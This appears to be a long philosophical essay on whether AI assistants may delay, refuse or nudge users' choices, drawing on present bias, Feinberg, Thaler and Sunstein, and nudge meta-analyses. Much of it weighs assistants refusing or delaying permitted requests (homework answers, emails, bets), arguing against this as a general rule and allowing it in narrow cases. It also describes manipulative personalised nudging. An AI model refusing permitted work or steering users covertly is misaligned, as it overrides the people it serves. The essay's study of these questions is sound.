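*LLMs as Oracles* (Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) studied how people ask language models to make subjective personal decisions for them, such as whether to quit a job or stay in a relationship. In 68,000 prompts from public collections, this use grew between 2023 and 2026 and was more common among younger users. The paper also analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their own histories. These people were often unaware that they were using AI this way, and expressed dissatisfaction when they saw the analysis. This is modest evidence that people, on reflection, prefer help with thinking to ready-made verdicts. The sample was small, and being told that one treats a chatbot as an oracle may itself cause dissatisfaction.

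Asking the user is the best response to almost every difficulty with the concept. It corrects wrong predictions and, if the answer isn't settled yet, lets the user form a preference that is largely their own. Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* proposes that the assistant act as an adviser rather than a decision-maker and often ask clarifying questions before advising. It also warns that an assistant can become annoying or push an agenda. For the woman and her father, one short remark about the earlier emails is probably enough, and a second would be nagging.

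Informing the user is nearly as safe, provided the assistant includes facts that favour her present wish. If it mentions the two emails she regretted, it should also mention her resolution to stop giving in. When the options are on a par or the choice is transformative, it should explain that more facts may not settle the matter, so that she doesn't mistake its suggestion for a discovery about herself.

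Delaying a user's action needs more care. An assistant that holds an email for ten minutes but shows a "send now" button leaves the decision with the user. Holding it for an hour against her wishes overrules her, and could lose her an auction if the email is a bid. A user's likely second thoughts justify offering a delay, and perhaps making a short one standard for messages that can't be recalled, but not imposing one on someone who has considered the offer and declined.

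The strongest argument for overriding a user's present wishes goes back to Railton. If a person's good is what an idealised version of them would want for them, then an assistant that follows that version's wishes does what is best for the person. But an assistant can only guess what those wishes would be, and even a correct guess about what is good for the user wouldn't show that the assistant may decide for them. Where an assistant may rightly refuse, as with a suspected fraud or a binding instruction the user gave earlier, the user's mistake or consent justifies the refusal, and a prediction that the user will regret their choice adds little to that justification.

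The exception is when the assistant can't ask. Suppose the woman schedules her email for eight in the morning and goes to sleep. At three, her father writes to apologise and asks her to forget the quarrel. The assistant can't reach her before eight, so whether it sends the email or holds it, it is acting on a guess about what she would want. It should hold the email, because a few hours' delay is much easier to undo than sending it. When she wakes, it should show her the apology and ask whether she still wants to send her email.

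## Whether present bias makes a choice less than voluntary

A user's mistake can justify an assistant in holding back, and so can a user's earlier consent. Some people would add present bias to these grounds. On their view, the student who drops Sunday's plan on Monday evening hasn't fully chosen to drop it, so an assistant that refuses to write the answers is only a soft paternalist. The argument runs:

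1. Interfering with a choice that harms the chooser is permissible when the choice is not voluntary enough.
2. Present bias makes choices less voluntary.
3. So interfering with present-biased choices is permissible.

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the first premise sets a threshold for voluntariness and the second only makes a comparison. A headache may make someone's choice of lunch slightly less voluntary, but it doesn't entitle the waiter to change the order. The argument works only if present bias makes a choice less voluntary than the situation requires.

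### How voluntary is voluntary enough

In *Harm to Self*, Feinberg (1986) lists the requirements for a perfectly voluntary choice. The chooser must be competent, know the facts and the likely consequences, and be free of coercion and manipulation. The chooser also must not be acting on impulse, tired, in pain, drunk, in the grip of a strong emotion or short of time. Hardly any real choice meets all these requirements. If only perfectly voluntary choices deserved protection, outsiders could interfere with nearly everything, and soft paternalism would differ little in practice from hard. Feinberg admits that his test in a 1971 paper, Aristotle's notion of deliberate choice, was too strict. Aristotle's notion of voluntary action is too lenient, since it includes what people do when drunk or in a rage, provided they know the circumstances.

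Feinberg solves this by letting the required level of voluntariness vary. A bystander need not intervene when someone is about to put cherry jam on their toast believing it is strawberry, but must step in when someone is about to put arsenic on their eggs, to find out whether they know what it is. The requirement rises with the size and probability of the possible harm, and with how hard it would be to undo, because nobody can correct a mistaken judgment about voluntariness once the harm is permanent.

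An outsider's low opinion of the goal does not raise the standard for how voluntary the choice must be. If an assistant demanded a more voluntary request because it considered television a poor reason to miss an evening's study, it would be bringing in its own values, which Feinberg regards as a compromise with hard paternalism.

The standard also depends on what the person is deciding. A severe headache may undermine someone's consent to a complicated contract, but they can still voluntarily take an aspirin. Tiredness is on Feinberg's list, but in Monday's request the student is deciding whether to rest, and tiredness is a good reason to rest. It would count more against the student's request if they were asking the assistant to withdraw them from the course.

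### What the unsafe bridge allows

In Mill's own version of the bridge case, in *On Liberty* (1859), an officer who has no time to give a warning may seize the person and turn them back. Mill saw no real infringement of liberty in this, since the person "does not desire to fall into the river". The officer can't be sure of that, but it is true of nearly everyone.

Feinberg treats this as a presumption that the person can rebut. The soft paternalist's brief check is meant to establish whether the choice is really the person's own, so the person doesn't have to show that it is wise.

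This gives an assistant very little power over homework. It nearly always has time to warn the student, because the warning can go in its reply. The presumption is also weak, since most people who put arsenic on their eggs have made a mistake, whereas plenty of students who ask for answers know what they are doing.

Another of Feinberg's cases applies better to assistants. Someone who is drunk and badly informed agrees to another person's dangerous proposal. Outsiders may stop the deal until morning, but a soft paternalist has no further objection if the person agrees again when sober and fully informed. An assistant that acts for its user is in the proposer's position, because it would be the one acting on impaired consent, so it has its own reason to wait.

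### Comparing present bias with other defects of choice

Present bias has little in common with coercion. A gunman makes somebody's options worse to control what they do, but nobody has threatened the student, whose options on Monday are the ones they foresaw on Sunday.

Present bias resembles ignorance only in some cases. A naive student who says "I'll do it tomorrow" may hold a false belief about what they will do. Feinberg, following Aristotle, distinguishes acting *in* ignorance from acting *because of* it, and this distinction matters in the β–δ model. The student who values the session at −1.6 on Monday would skip it even if they knew they would never make it up. But in the four Saturdays example, the naive person goes to the cinema on the second Saturday only because they expect to write the report on the third. If they foresaw the delay, they would write it at once, as the sophisticated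 person does. Their delay is less than voluntary because of an ordinary factual error, which an assistant can correct by pointing it out.

Drunkenness clouds a person's reasoning, whereas a present-biased student can reason perfectly well and still give the future less weight. Drunkenness also passes, but the student has the same β every day, and on Sunday would be just as biased about a tempting offer for that day. If present bias alone made a choice involuntary, there would be no unbiased day on which to ask the student again.

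Compulsion differs from present bias because people under compulsion are largely unresponsive to ordinary incentives. If the benefit of Monday's session rose from 14 to 17, the student would value it at −10 + 0.6 × 17 = +0.2 and would study. The phone users who cut their screen time when researchers paid them also responded to an incentive.

Ordinary weakness of will is the closest match. A weak-willed person might judge that studying would be better but watch television anyway. Voorhoeve (2012), in *Response to Rabin*, argues that present bias only sometimes works like this. He describes a smoker for whom smoking brings 10, 7 and 0 units of welfare over three periods, while abstaining brings 6 in each. Abstaining gives more welfare in total, 18 units to 17. But someone who gives the present double weight scores smoking at 27 and abstaining at 24, and so smokes.

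Voorhoeve points out that this smoker may have all the facts, deliberate well and be fully in control, with preferences that simply change whenever a pleasure becomes immediate. Voorhoeve considers the choice fully voluntary in that case, but not if a craving has distorted the smoker's view of the evidence or the smoker has decided to abstain and failed.

Feinberg is less willing to say this about weakness of will. He thinks a person who knowingly lights another cigarette against their better judgment may still be acting voluntarily, and that forcing them to stop would infringe their autonomy. But they may ask in advance to be restrained, as Ulysses did. Feinberg's view seems better when the stakes are low, since people act against their better judgment many times a week and would resent an assistant that treated each lapse as a loss of capacity.

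Both views raise a problem for the second premise. A low β describes a pattern in what people choose, but that pattern could come from a change of preference, a clouded mind or a failure to carry out a decision. Whether the choice is voluntary depends on which of these caused it.

### The unwilling smoker and the glad dessert eater

Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971) offers a way to separate these cases. A first-order desire is a desire to do something, such as smoke. A second-order desire is a desire about one's own desires, such as wanting not to be moved by the craving to smoke. Frankfurt contrasted a drug addict who hates the addiction with one who is glad of it. The unwilling addict can meaningfully say that the force moving them to take the drug isn't their own.

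Suppose two people plan in the morning to abstain, one from cigarettes and the other from dessert, and both give in that evening. They might have the same β. The smoker lights up while wishing they had resisted the craving. The other person decides that the resolution was joyless and eats a chocolate tart with pleasure. An economist who recorded only their plans and choices would see the same reversal in both, but by Frankfurt's test only the smoker is divided. In the terms of *Internal and External Paternalism* (Ben-Moshe, 2023), the smoker is mistaken by a standard within their own outlook, while a critic of the dessert eater would have to bring a standard from outside.

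Gary Watson objected in *Free Agency* (1975) that second-order desires are just more desires, so it is unclear why they should settle what a person really wants. They can also come from other people's opinions, since someone may wish they didn't enjoy dessert only because their family comments on their weight. Frankfurt's test is therefore more useful for deciding what to ask a user than for justifying a refusal. The assistant can ask the smoker, "Do you want help resisting this?", because only the smoker can say whether they have that second-order desire.

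### How large present bias is

*Working over Time* (Augenblick, Niederle and Sprenger, 2015) compared present bias over work with present bias over money. People divided tedious tasks between an earlier and a later date, once in advance and again when the earlier date arrived. Someone without present bias would tend to make the same division both times. Choices about work showed considerably more inconsistency than choices about money, which showed very little. People who were more biased about work were more likely to want a binding commitment, which suggests that some of them did not endorse their bias.

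*Meta-Analysis of Present-Bias Estimation Using Convex Time Budgets* (Imai, Rutter and Camerer, 2019) combined 220 estimates of β from 28 articles that used this method, in which participants divide a budget between dates. Its best estimate of the overall average was 0.95. *A Meta-Analysis of Quasi-Hyperbolic Discounting* (Cheung, Tymula and Wang, 2025) covered 86 studies and found stronger bias, especially for rewards other than money. The table shows what each average would mean for a study session that takes 10 units of effort, with δ = 1.

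| Estimate | β | The person plans the session, then drops it, if the benefit is between |
|---|---|---|
| Imai and colleagues, money | 0.98 | 10 and 10.2 |
| Imai and colleagues, effort | 0.88 | 10 and 11.4 |
| Cheung and colleagues, money | 0.94 | 10 and 10.7 |
| Cheung and colleagues, non-monetary rewards | 0.75 | 10 and 13.3 |
| The student in the running example | 0.60 | 10 and 16.7 |

A student with any of these average values would go through with a session worth 14. Ordinary present bias overturns only plans that were barely worth making, so when someone abandons a clearly good plan, either their bias is unusually strong or there is another cause.

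The averages are uncertain. About 77% of the estimates of β that Imai and colleagues collected were below 1, so nearly a quarter showed no present bias or the reverse. Less precise studies tended to report stronger bias, which can happen when researchers leave unexpected results unpublished. After correcting for this, Imai and colleagues put β close to 1 for money and at 0.90 to 0.93 for effort, though the effort figures rest on only nine studies and one of the corrections left no clear bias. Cheung and colleagues also corrected for selective reporting, but they found no sign of it for rewards other than money. Their 95% confidence intervals for β are 0.905 to 0.972 for money and 0.643 to 0.857 for other rewards.

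Experiments may also miss some of the bias. People rarely spend money at the moment they receive it, so they may be patient about payment dates but impatient for pleasures. Reddinger (2025) had workers divide 30 to 50 minutes of tasks between two weeks and found far greater present bias when the immediate consequence was certain, as it is with Monday's effort.

### Judging one person from a message

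The studies that Imai and colleagues reviewed asked about 22 questions on average to estimate β and the other parameters. An assistant often has one sentence. Three students might all write, "I can't face this tonight, just give me the answers":

| Student | β | Effort tonight | Value of studying on Monday | Value with every moment counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongly present-biased | 0.6 | 10 | −1.6 | +4 |
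| Slightly biased after a hard day | 0.9 | 13 | −0.4 | +1 |
| Unbiased and exhausted | 1 | 15 | −1 | −1 |

Refusing might help the first student a lot and the second a little, but it would hurt the third, and the assistant can't tell from the message which of them is writing.

A record of the user's behavior in other areas may not help much either. Augenblick and colleagues found almost no correlation between a person's present bias over money and over work. In an experiment with 697 low-income Chinese high-school students, Cheung, Tymula and Wang found a moderate correlation between present bias over money and over food, and their measures predicted drinking and school performance. Since the evidence is mixed, an assistant shouldn't infer from a user's overspending that present bias is why they want to skip their homework.

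Average present bias can still justify a step that burdens each user very little, such as a sentence about the exam. But users don't report their own degree of present bias (β), so for anything stronger, the assistant should look for defects in the choice that show in what they say. For example, users say that they have been drinking, that the caller wants an answer in five minutes, or that they will definitely catch up tomorrow.

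### Critics on both sides

Defenders of the second premise can appeal to how common cognitive biases are. *A Restriction Maybe, but is it Paternalism?*, by the philosopher J. D. Trout, argues that biases routinely prevent people from exercising their autonomy, sometimes seriously enough to justify institutions intervening, and that much of this intervention isn't paternalistic. Mill gives this view some support, since he would also have allowed the officer to stop someone in a "state of excitement or absorption" that prevented them from reflecting.

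If every departure from perfect prudence makes a choice involuntary, a soft paternalist can forbid whatever a hard paternalist would, while claiming to respect the person's will. Feinberg defends gamblers and adventurers who sincerely prefer excitement to security and don't regret it when they lose. He counts their choices as voluntary because they express settled values, even if they may be unreasonable. The legal scholar Thaddeus Pope, who defends hard paternalism, thinks Feinberg himself stretched soft paternalism to cover interference that is really hard paternalism.

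Others would justify intervening without claiming that the choice is less than voluntary. Hanna argues in *Paternalism and Impairment* that anti-paternalists cannot convincingly show that autonomy doesn't protect impaired choices, including choices made in emotional distress. A grieving person who resigns from their job is still running their own life. If it is right to stop them, Hanna thinks, the good consequences probably justify it, and good consequences could justify stopping a calm person too. According to a review in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hanna answers the complaint that paternalism insults people by saying that hardly anyone still feels insulted by seat-belt laws.

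In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) uses evidence of human error to defend coercion. According to Cass Sunstein's summary, quoted in First Things' *Justifying Paternalism*, Conly holds that Mill was quite wrong about how well people choose, because they eat too much, borrow too much and save too little. On this view, whether to interfere should depend on the costs and benefits in each case, and no general principle about the value of choice rules out interference.

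Hanna's challenge is serious for anyone who thinks that distress removes autonomy. It is weaker against a brief delay, which leaves the grieving person free to resign next week. Conly is at least candid, but her approach supports fewer refusals by assistants than one might expect. Suppose an assistant refuses to write answers for ten students. One of them studies and gains 4 units, while the other nine get the answers elsewhere and each lose half a unit in time and annoyance. Together, the students gain 4 units and lose 4.5. These numbers are invented, and a government that bans a product has more control over the outcome. But a hard paternalist who built an assistant would have to make this calculation, and might well decide to let it write the answers.

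### Matching the response to the request

Present bias doesn't by itself make a choice involuntary enough to override, so the original argument fails as a general rule. Some present-biased requests also involve alcohol, panic or a false belief, and the assistant can apply Feinberg's sliding standard to those. Feinberg doubts that voluntariness comes in measurable units, so the assistant has to rank cases by judgment.

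| Request | Stakes | Signs about voluntariness | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tired student, with no binding instruction in force, asks for the answers | One evening's learning, which the student can make up | Knows about the exam and wants to rest | Answer, with a sentence about the exam |
| Someone who said last week that they hate smoking asks for a carton of cigarettes | Small for one carton, grave over many years | Informed, but perhaps divided | Ask once, then order if they say yes |
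| Someone who says they have drunk two bottles of wine wants to bet £30,000 of savings on a football match | Grave and probably permanent | Drunk, by their own account | Delay until morning, or decline if the match starts sooner |

Small changes can move a request up or down the scale. If the student says they will learn the material tomorrow, and has said the same on each of the last four Mondays, the assistant should point this out and ask once whether they still want the answers. If the smoker says they have given up trying to quit and want no more questions, the assistant should place the order.

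The smoker might also welcome the offer of a delay. Imai and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Augenblick in which moving the immediate payoff back by a few hours substantially reduced present bias. This suggests offering delivery tomorrow, which delays the pleasure, rather than showing a confirmation screen 20 minutes before the cigarettes arrive, which delays only the decision. At least where both work equally well, Voorhoeve likewise prefers measures that let people control themselves, such as Australia's requirement that gambling firms let customers ban themselves, to heavy taxes on gambling like Singapore's.

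The delay for the drunk gambler has a different purpose, to let them sober up, so the assistant may impose it. If the match starts at midnight, waiting until morning amounts to refusing, and the assistant should say so. Suppose the user returns the next day, sober, and asks to bet the same sum on another match. The stakes still call for a high standard, so the assistant should check that they understand the odds and can name what they would lose. If they can, Conly might still want the assistant to refuse, but on Feinberg's view the user's own good is no longer a reason to stop the bet.

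## Nudges, defaults and friction in assistants

An assistant that has no right to stop a sober gambler's bet must still decide how to present it. It might mention the odds before the possible winnings, or ask for a final yes before it places the bet. Such nudges can steer a choice by changing how the options appear, without removing any of them or making them much harder or more expensive to choose. An assistant may sometimes nudge users even when it has no right to refuse them, but it should be willing to explain each nudge. The average nudge probably has little effect on what people choose.

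### Libertarian paternalism

The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein set out the best-known defence of nudging in *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003). They wanted employers, governments and others who design choices to steer people towards what makes them better off, while leaving them free to choose otherwise. They proposed to measure "better off" as objectively as possible, and counted a choice as inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited mental ability and no lack of willpower. Their better-known standard, that people should be better off "as judged by themselves", came later, and Sunstein restates it in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics*.

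Thaler and Sunstein's main example is a cafeteria whose director discovers that the order of the food affects what people take. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, arrange it at random, or try to make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein doubt that anyone would advocate the last two options, and conclude that a form of paternalism is unavoidable.

A cafeteria director has to put the food in some order, and any order will affect what people eat, but that doesn't make paternalism unavoidable. On Thaler and Sunstein's own definition, a policy is paternalistic only if someone selects it to influence people for their own good. A director who puts the soup first because it keeps the queue moving influences her customers without being paternalistic.

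Unlike the director, an assistant can also ask each user what they want. Thaler and Sunstein considered a similar proposal for pensions, in which employers would make every worker choose whether to join. They replied that compulsory choice is another arrangement with its own effects. It produced more enrolment than an opt-in scheme but less than automatic enrolment, and many workers would rather not choose at all.

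Both points apply to assistants. The wording of a question can influence the answer, and a user who says "just pick one" doesn't want to be questioned. But asking takes a few seconds, and an assistant can ask once how the user likes options arranged and remember the answer. It can't avoid influencing people, but it can often let them decide in which direction. Random order also makes more sense for an assistant than for a cafeteria. If the assistant doesn't know which of two products suits a user better, shuffling them at least avoids pushing millions of people towards the same one.

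### Six ways to steer one purchase

Suppose a user writes on the evening of payday, "My phone is slow. Get me a new one, up to £900." The assistant knows the user is saving £300 a month for a deposit on a flat. It finds a £900 phone with an excellent camera, a £450 phone that is otherwise just as good, and a shop that will replace the old phone's battery for £60.

An assistant could start with a default, which is what happens if the user does nothing more. For example, it could say that it will order the £450 phone at eight tomorrow morning unless the user objects. Thaler and Sunstein suggest that people keep defaults because they treat them as advice and because changing them takes effort. In a chat, typing "no, the other one" takes hardly any effort, so the implied advice probably matters more. A default that spends money is risky because the user may fall asleep before reading the message,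 so it is safer to buy nothing until the user replies.

The assistant could also steer the user by listing the battery first and the £900 phone last, and this order may matter more when it reads the list aloud. Or it could remind the user that they're saving £300 a month for their deposit. A reminder is the easiest of these tools to defend, because it works by giving the user a reason they already accept. The user may weigh the deposit more seriously if the reminder comes before they see any phones than after they've decided they want one.

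The assistant could add friction, making the purchase slower or more laborious, perhaps by asking the user to type out the price. It could also personalise the framing. If it has noticed that hours of work deter this user more than prices do, it could say that the better camera would take an extra 30 hours of work to pay for at £15 an hour.

The β–δ model shows a weakness of friction. Suppose the more expensive phone would give a user 8 extra units of enjoyment, nearly all of it this week while the phone is new, but spending the extra £450 would leave them 10 units worse off later. With a β of 0.6, the user values the upgrade at 8 − 0.6 × 10 = +2 and wants it, although its value is 8 − 10 = −2 when every moment counts equally. A keen photographer with no present bias would get 12 units of enjoyment and so values the upgrade at 12 − 10 = +2. Both want the phone equally strongly, so the same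 friction would deter both or neither.

A tedious form that causes 1.5 units of annoyance would stop neither of them and leave both worse off. One that causes 2.5 units would stop both, which helps the first user but deprives the photographer of a good purchase. The form can separate people only by how much they want the phone now, not by why they want it.

The assistant could do better by asking, "Would you still want this one if it arrived next month?" That puts both the enjoyment and the cost in the future, so the first user values the upgrade at 0.6 × (8 − 10) = −1.2, while the photographer still values it at +2. If both answer honestly, the first user learns that they want the phone only if it comes right away, and the photographer loses a few seconds. Both can still order the phone tonight.

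### Sunstein's choice engines

Sunstein has proposed using AI "choice engines" to tailor this kind of help to each person. He introduced them in *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (2024) and developed the idea in *Brave New World?* (2024, published in a law journal in 2025). A person enters their circumstances, needs and values, and the engine recommends one or more options. For example, it might label three cars Good, Better and Best, explain the ranking, and show other cars on request. People could choose between a simple version and one that gives them all the information.

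Sunstein argues that measures aimed at everyone often miss the people who need them. Calorie labels seem to affect people with good self-control more than people with poor self-control. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and people in a large sample would have paid about $1 on average to avoid seeing them. An AI system that knew its users could leave alone those who don't need such measures.

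A choice engine would try to correct internalities, the costs that people's choices impose on their future selves. Sunstein imagines a car that costs $800 more than another but saves $8,000 in fuel over ten years. He cites a study in which buyers treated a dollar of future fuel costs as worth only 16 to 39 cents of the purchase price. An engine could ask how far someone drives, add the fuel costs to the price, show when each cost is due and rank the cars by the total. Sunstein's standard for a rational choice is close to temporal neutrality. But he admits that other research finds car buyers quite attentive to fuel costs, so an engine shouldn't assume that everyone who picks a less fuel-efficient car is present-biased.

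An engine might only recommend an option, or it might add extra clicks and questions like "are you sure you want to?" Sunstein also describes a highly paternalistic engine that forbids every option except the one it recommends, or makes the others extremely hard to get. That isn't nudging, and an assistant that did it would need the same kind of justification as a refusal.

Sunstein worries that engines may have too little information about their users, be biased, or serve designers who want people's money. When he asked ChatGPT for a manipulative guide to selling an expensive car, it produced ten tactics, including false urgency and a decoy model that makes the target car look like good value. He wants to extend consumer protection law to AI, with possible limits on hidden fees and on "dominated" options, roughly those that are worse than an available alternative in some way and better in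 none. These limits would help, but users also need to know what determines an engine's ranking. The £900 phone has no hidden fee and has the better camera, so an engine that always ranked it first because it earned the most commission would break neither rule.

In *Liberal AI* (2026), Sunstein argues that choice engines can serve the liberal values of autonomy and dignity because they help people overcome ignorance and bias while leaving them free to choose. Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that the greatest danger comes from these engines working well. Mill thought people develop judgment by making choices, much as they develop muscles by using them. Someone who lets an engine pick every car, insurance policy and medical treatment for ten years still has all the options, but may no longer be able to assess them. The better the engine performs, the more sensible it is to defer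 to it, and the less practice the person gets. That person would also struggle to notice if the engine began to exploit them.

That last point should worry even people who care only about results. But the essay's evidence comes from students and programmers who used AI in their work, so the claim that people will lose judgment about cars and phones is a prediction. People also have limited attention, and someone who finds phones boring may prefer to save it for choosing the flat. Sunstein argues that respecting a person's wish not to choose isn't paternalistic. An engine can reduce the danger by doing the research and leaving the trade-off to the user. For the phone, it could tell the user that the better camera would delay the deposit by six weeks and ask which matters more.

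### How much nudges change behaviour

Both sides in that dispute assume that steering works well. In a 2022 meta-analysis of more than 200 studies of nudges, Mertens and colleagues reported that nudges shifted behaviour by an average of 0.43 standard deviations (d = 0.43). Researchers usually call that small to medium, but it would be impressive for something as easy as rearranging a menu.

Selective publication inflates this average. Maier, Bartoš and colleagues (2022), in *No evidence for nudging after adjusting for publication bias*, reanalysed the same data with a method that averages over several models of how this happens. They ran it on all the results and then on only the most precise result from each study:

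| Type of nudge | Uncorrected d | Corrected, all results | Corrected, most precise results |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nudges | 0.43 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Information, such as labels | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Structure, such as defaults | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.23 |
| Assistance, such as reminders | 0.22 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| All nudges about finance | 0.23 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The evidence was inconclusive for structure nudges and favoured no average effect for information and assistance nudges. Effects varied widely within every group except finance, so some nudges may work well even where the average is zero. The lack of wide variation in finance is discouraging for attempts to reduce spending with reminders.

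Szaszi, Higney and colleagues (2022) put the corrected average effect at −0.01 in *No reason to expect large and consistent effects of nudge interventions*. But *What is the Effect of Nudging?* (Replication Index, 2026) points out that no single average can show what a particular nudge does. Nudges include interventions as different as a pension default and a picture of a carrot.

Stefano DellaVigna and Elizabeth Linos avoided the problem of missing studies by obtaining every trial run by two large American "nudge units", teams that test nudges for government agencies. According to Dung (2025), in *The Effectiveness of Nudging and Its Ethical Implications*, the 126 trials averaged about 10,000 participants each and changed behaviour by 1.4 percentage points, while the academic studies averaged 484 participants and 8.7 points. Uri, Joe and Leif (2022), in *Meaningless Means #2*, object that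 the 8.7 figure combines results that can't sensibly be averaged, so the exact ratio means little. The 1.4 figure is a better guide to what a large organisation can expect. An effect of that size would still be important for an assistant with ten million users, because it would change the behaviour of 140,000 people, whether the nudge helped or harmed them.

Researchers still disagree about how well nudges work. *Emotion Beyond Bias* (Conti, Bortolotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a synthesis of 14 meta-analyses, covering 1,638 studies, that found an average effect size of 0.27. One kind of correction barely changed that average, but another, for the tendency of small studies to report large effects, reduced it to about zero. The second correction may be too strong. The most reasonable reading seems to be that nudges have a small positive effect on average, with a few working well and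 many not working at all.

Automatic enrolment in pensions is one of the strong nudges, at least at first. Thaler and Sunstein cite a company where it raised initial enrolment from 49% to 86%. They also note that where employers add to workers' contributions, most workers eventually join anyway, so part of the gain is only an earlier start. In *Smaller than We Thought?* (2024), James Choi, David Laibson and colleagues found that automatic enrolment adds much less to long-run saving than the early figures suggested, partly because many people withdraw the money when they change jobs. The phone buyer could similarly undo a nudge by saving £450 tonight and spending it on headphones next week. A developer who wants to know whether nudges help people save should therefore measure their savings rather than how often they pick the cheaper phone.

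### Six kinds of friction in a chatbot

Few experiments have tested friction inside a chatbot. Chen and Gero (2026), in *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots*, had 24 people write short paragraphs of 50 to 80 words on topics such as nuclear power. Each person used six chatbots with built-in friction and one ordinary chatbot, and wrote one paragraph without AI. Afterwards they rated from 1 to 5 how much each paragraph felt like their own. Later they tried to recall what they had written and to pick out their own sentences from similar ones.

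| Design | How it worked | Gain in ownership over the ordinary chatbot | Better recall? | Better recognition? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elenchus | The chatbot only asked questions | 2.25 | Yes | Yes |
| Think Multiplier | Prompts needed 20 words, and replies were about half as long as the prompt | 1.92 | Yes | No clear difference |
| Less is More | Each reply was one sentence | 1.38 | Yes | Yes |
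| Timer Lockout | Replies vanished after 15 seconds | 1.21 | Yes | No clear difference |
| User Echo | Users drafted an answer before seeing the reply | 1.04 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Hold Reveal | Users held down four keys to see the reply | 1.00 | Yes | No clear difference |

All six designs took more work and more time than the ordinary chatbot, and on average they also took longer than writing without AI. Writing without AI produced the strongest sense of ownership and the best average recall, so for these tasks it would have been the better choice for people who wanted to remember their own paragraph. Someone who wants help as well as involvement might still choose Elenchus, but the study didn't measure whether any design improved the writing.

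Some participants got around the friction. One padded prompts with strings of repeated letters to reach 20 words, and another pasted in text the chatbot had already written. The Elenchus design was useful to people who hadn't yet formed a view, but it frustrated a participant who had one and wanted supporting facts. When asked to design their own chatbot, many participants wanted friction they could switch on and off.

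Writing a paragraph is very different from buying a phone, and hour-long sessions with 24 people can't show what happens over months. Still, Chen and Gero make a point that applies to spending. Making a chatbot's help harder to reach may discourage people from using it, but if the aim is understanding, the effort should go into thinking. Asking the phone buyer what they would give up for the camera makes them think, which five confirmation screens would not do. Chen and Gero also rejected long waits as too punitive for a single chat reply, but an overnight wait would be more proportionate for a £900 purchase, especially if the user had switched it on beforehand.

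### Manipulation and the "hypernudge"

One objection to nudges is that they steer people without their knowledge. This is a particular problem with assistants, because each user sees their own set of options and can't compare it with anyone else's. The assistant can answer the objection by explaining its choices: "I've put the £450 phone first because you're saving for a deposit." Explaining a nudge probably won't weaken it much. Conti and colleagues cite research in which nudges worked equally well whether or not people knew about them, and their effect depended more on whether people already wanted the option. A warning about a harmful nudge may therefore not help people resist it, so they also need to be able to turn it off.

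Dung argues that weak effects make nudging harder to justify. A covert nudge that changes one person's choice in a hundred still hides its purpose from the other ninety-nine, so a weaker effect reduces the nudge's benefits more than it reduces the wrong done. The argument is convincing for hidden framing but weak against open reminders, because they conceal nothing.

In 2017, the legal scholar Karen Yeung coined the term "hypernudge" for steering that draws on a constant flow of data about people and adjusts as they respond. A cafeteria keeps its fruit in the same place for every customer, but an assistant could mention the hours of work needed to pay for a purchase on one occasion and the user's disappointed parents on the next, then keep using whichever stopped the purchase. Sunstein would rightly reply that personalisation also lets an engine leave the photographer alone. But he acknowledges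 that the data used to identify who needs help can also be used to work out how to exploit them.

An assistant should therefore use what it knows about a user to decide which facts are relevant, not to find the wording the user is least able to resist. The deposit is relevant because the user cares about it. Giving a price in hours of work may help if the user likes to think about prices that way. If the assistant's only honest explanation for its wording would be "I put it like this because you usually give in when I do", it should use different words.

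### Better off by whose judgment

The standard "as judged by themselves" can be circular. A user who ends up with the £450 phone may be glad of the savings, while the same user with the £900 phone may be glad of the camera. Either nudge would then seem to have succeeded. Thaler and Sunstein raised a version of this problem in 2003, noting that if most people accept whatever default they get, their choices can't show which default to set. One of their suggestions was to prefer the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of, but people may stay in a bad plan out of inertia. Cosmos Institute adds that an engine which corrects biases must first classify some of a person's wishes as biases, and that using it may gradually lead the person to agree with those classifications.

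Thaler and Sunstein reply that sometimes most people favour the same option whichever one they start with. This reply works for hidden fees, which hardly anyone is glad to have paid. For the phone, the assistant could ask, before showing any options, how much the camera and the deposit matter to the user, so that the options can't influence the answer. If the user's answer still changes with the wording of the question, the assistant should describe the two phones as evenly as it can and let the user pick.

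### Teaching people to choose

Critics of nudging, such as the psychologist Ralph Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff, often prefer boosts, which build people's skills. If a shop offers the £900 phone for £42 a month over two years, the assistant could show the user how to multiply the payments to get a total of £1,008. The user could then do the same in a shop with no assistant, or check the assistant's recommendations. Teaching this skill also partly addresses the Cosmos Institute's worry about lost judgment. In *Behavioral Economics and Paternalism* (2013), Sunstein himself listed reduced learning among the main objections to paternalism.

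Sunstein notes that many people find it hard to tell a boost from a nudge that informs, and the monthly payments example shows why. In the same sentence, an assistant might tell the user that the total is £1,008, which is a nudge, and show them how to work it out, which is a boost. Boosts also take time that people may not want to spend.

Conti and colleagues predict that nudges suit one-off choices and will do less for behaviour that people have to keep up, where skills matter more. Nobody has tested this directly, but it suggests that the assistant could offer to set up an automatic transfer to the deposit account every payday, which the user has to approve only once, and teach the user the sum about monthly payments to help with recurring temptations. If the user wants neither and still asks for the £900 phone, the assistant should order it.

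## How companies profit from present bias

A company that takes a percentage of each sale earns more if a user buys a £900 phone than if they replace their old phone's battery for £60. A present-biased user will sometimes choose the more profitable option unprompted, so the company can benefit without deceiving anyone. Economists explained how firms profit from present bias long before AI assistants existed, using gyms and credit cards as their main examples.

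### Paying for sessions nobody attends

Suppose a study app sells coaching sessions for 5 each or for a flat 30 a month. A student expects to attend ten sessions a month, which would cost 50, so the flat fee looks cheaper. They attend only four, which would have cost 20 at the per-session price.

Present bias can cause this mistake. Suppose each of ten sessions brings a later benefit of 14 and requires effort of 8 on four evenings and 10 on the other six. A naive student with a β of 0.6 expects to find all ten worthwhile. But on the night, an easy session is worth −8 + 0.6 × 14 = +0.4 and a hard one −1.6, so the student attends only the four easy ones.

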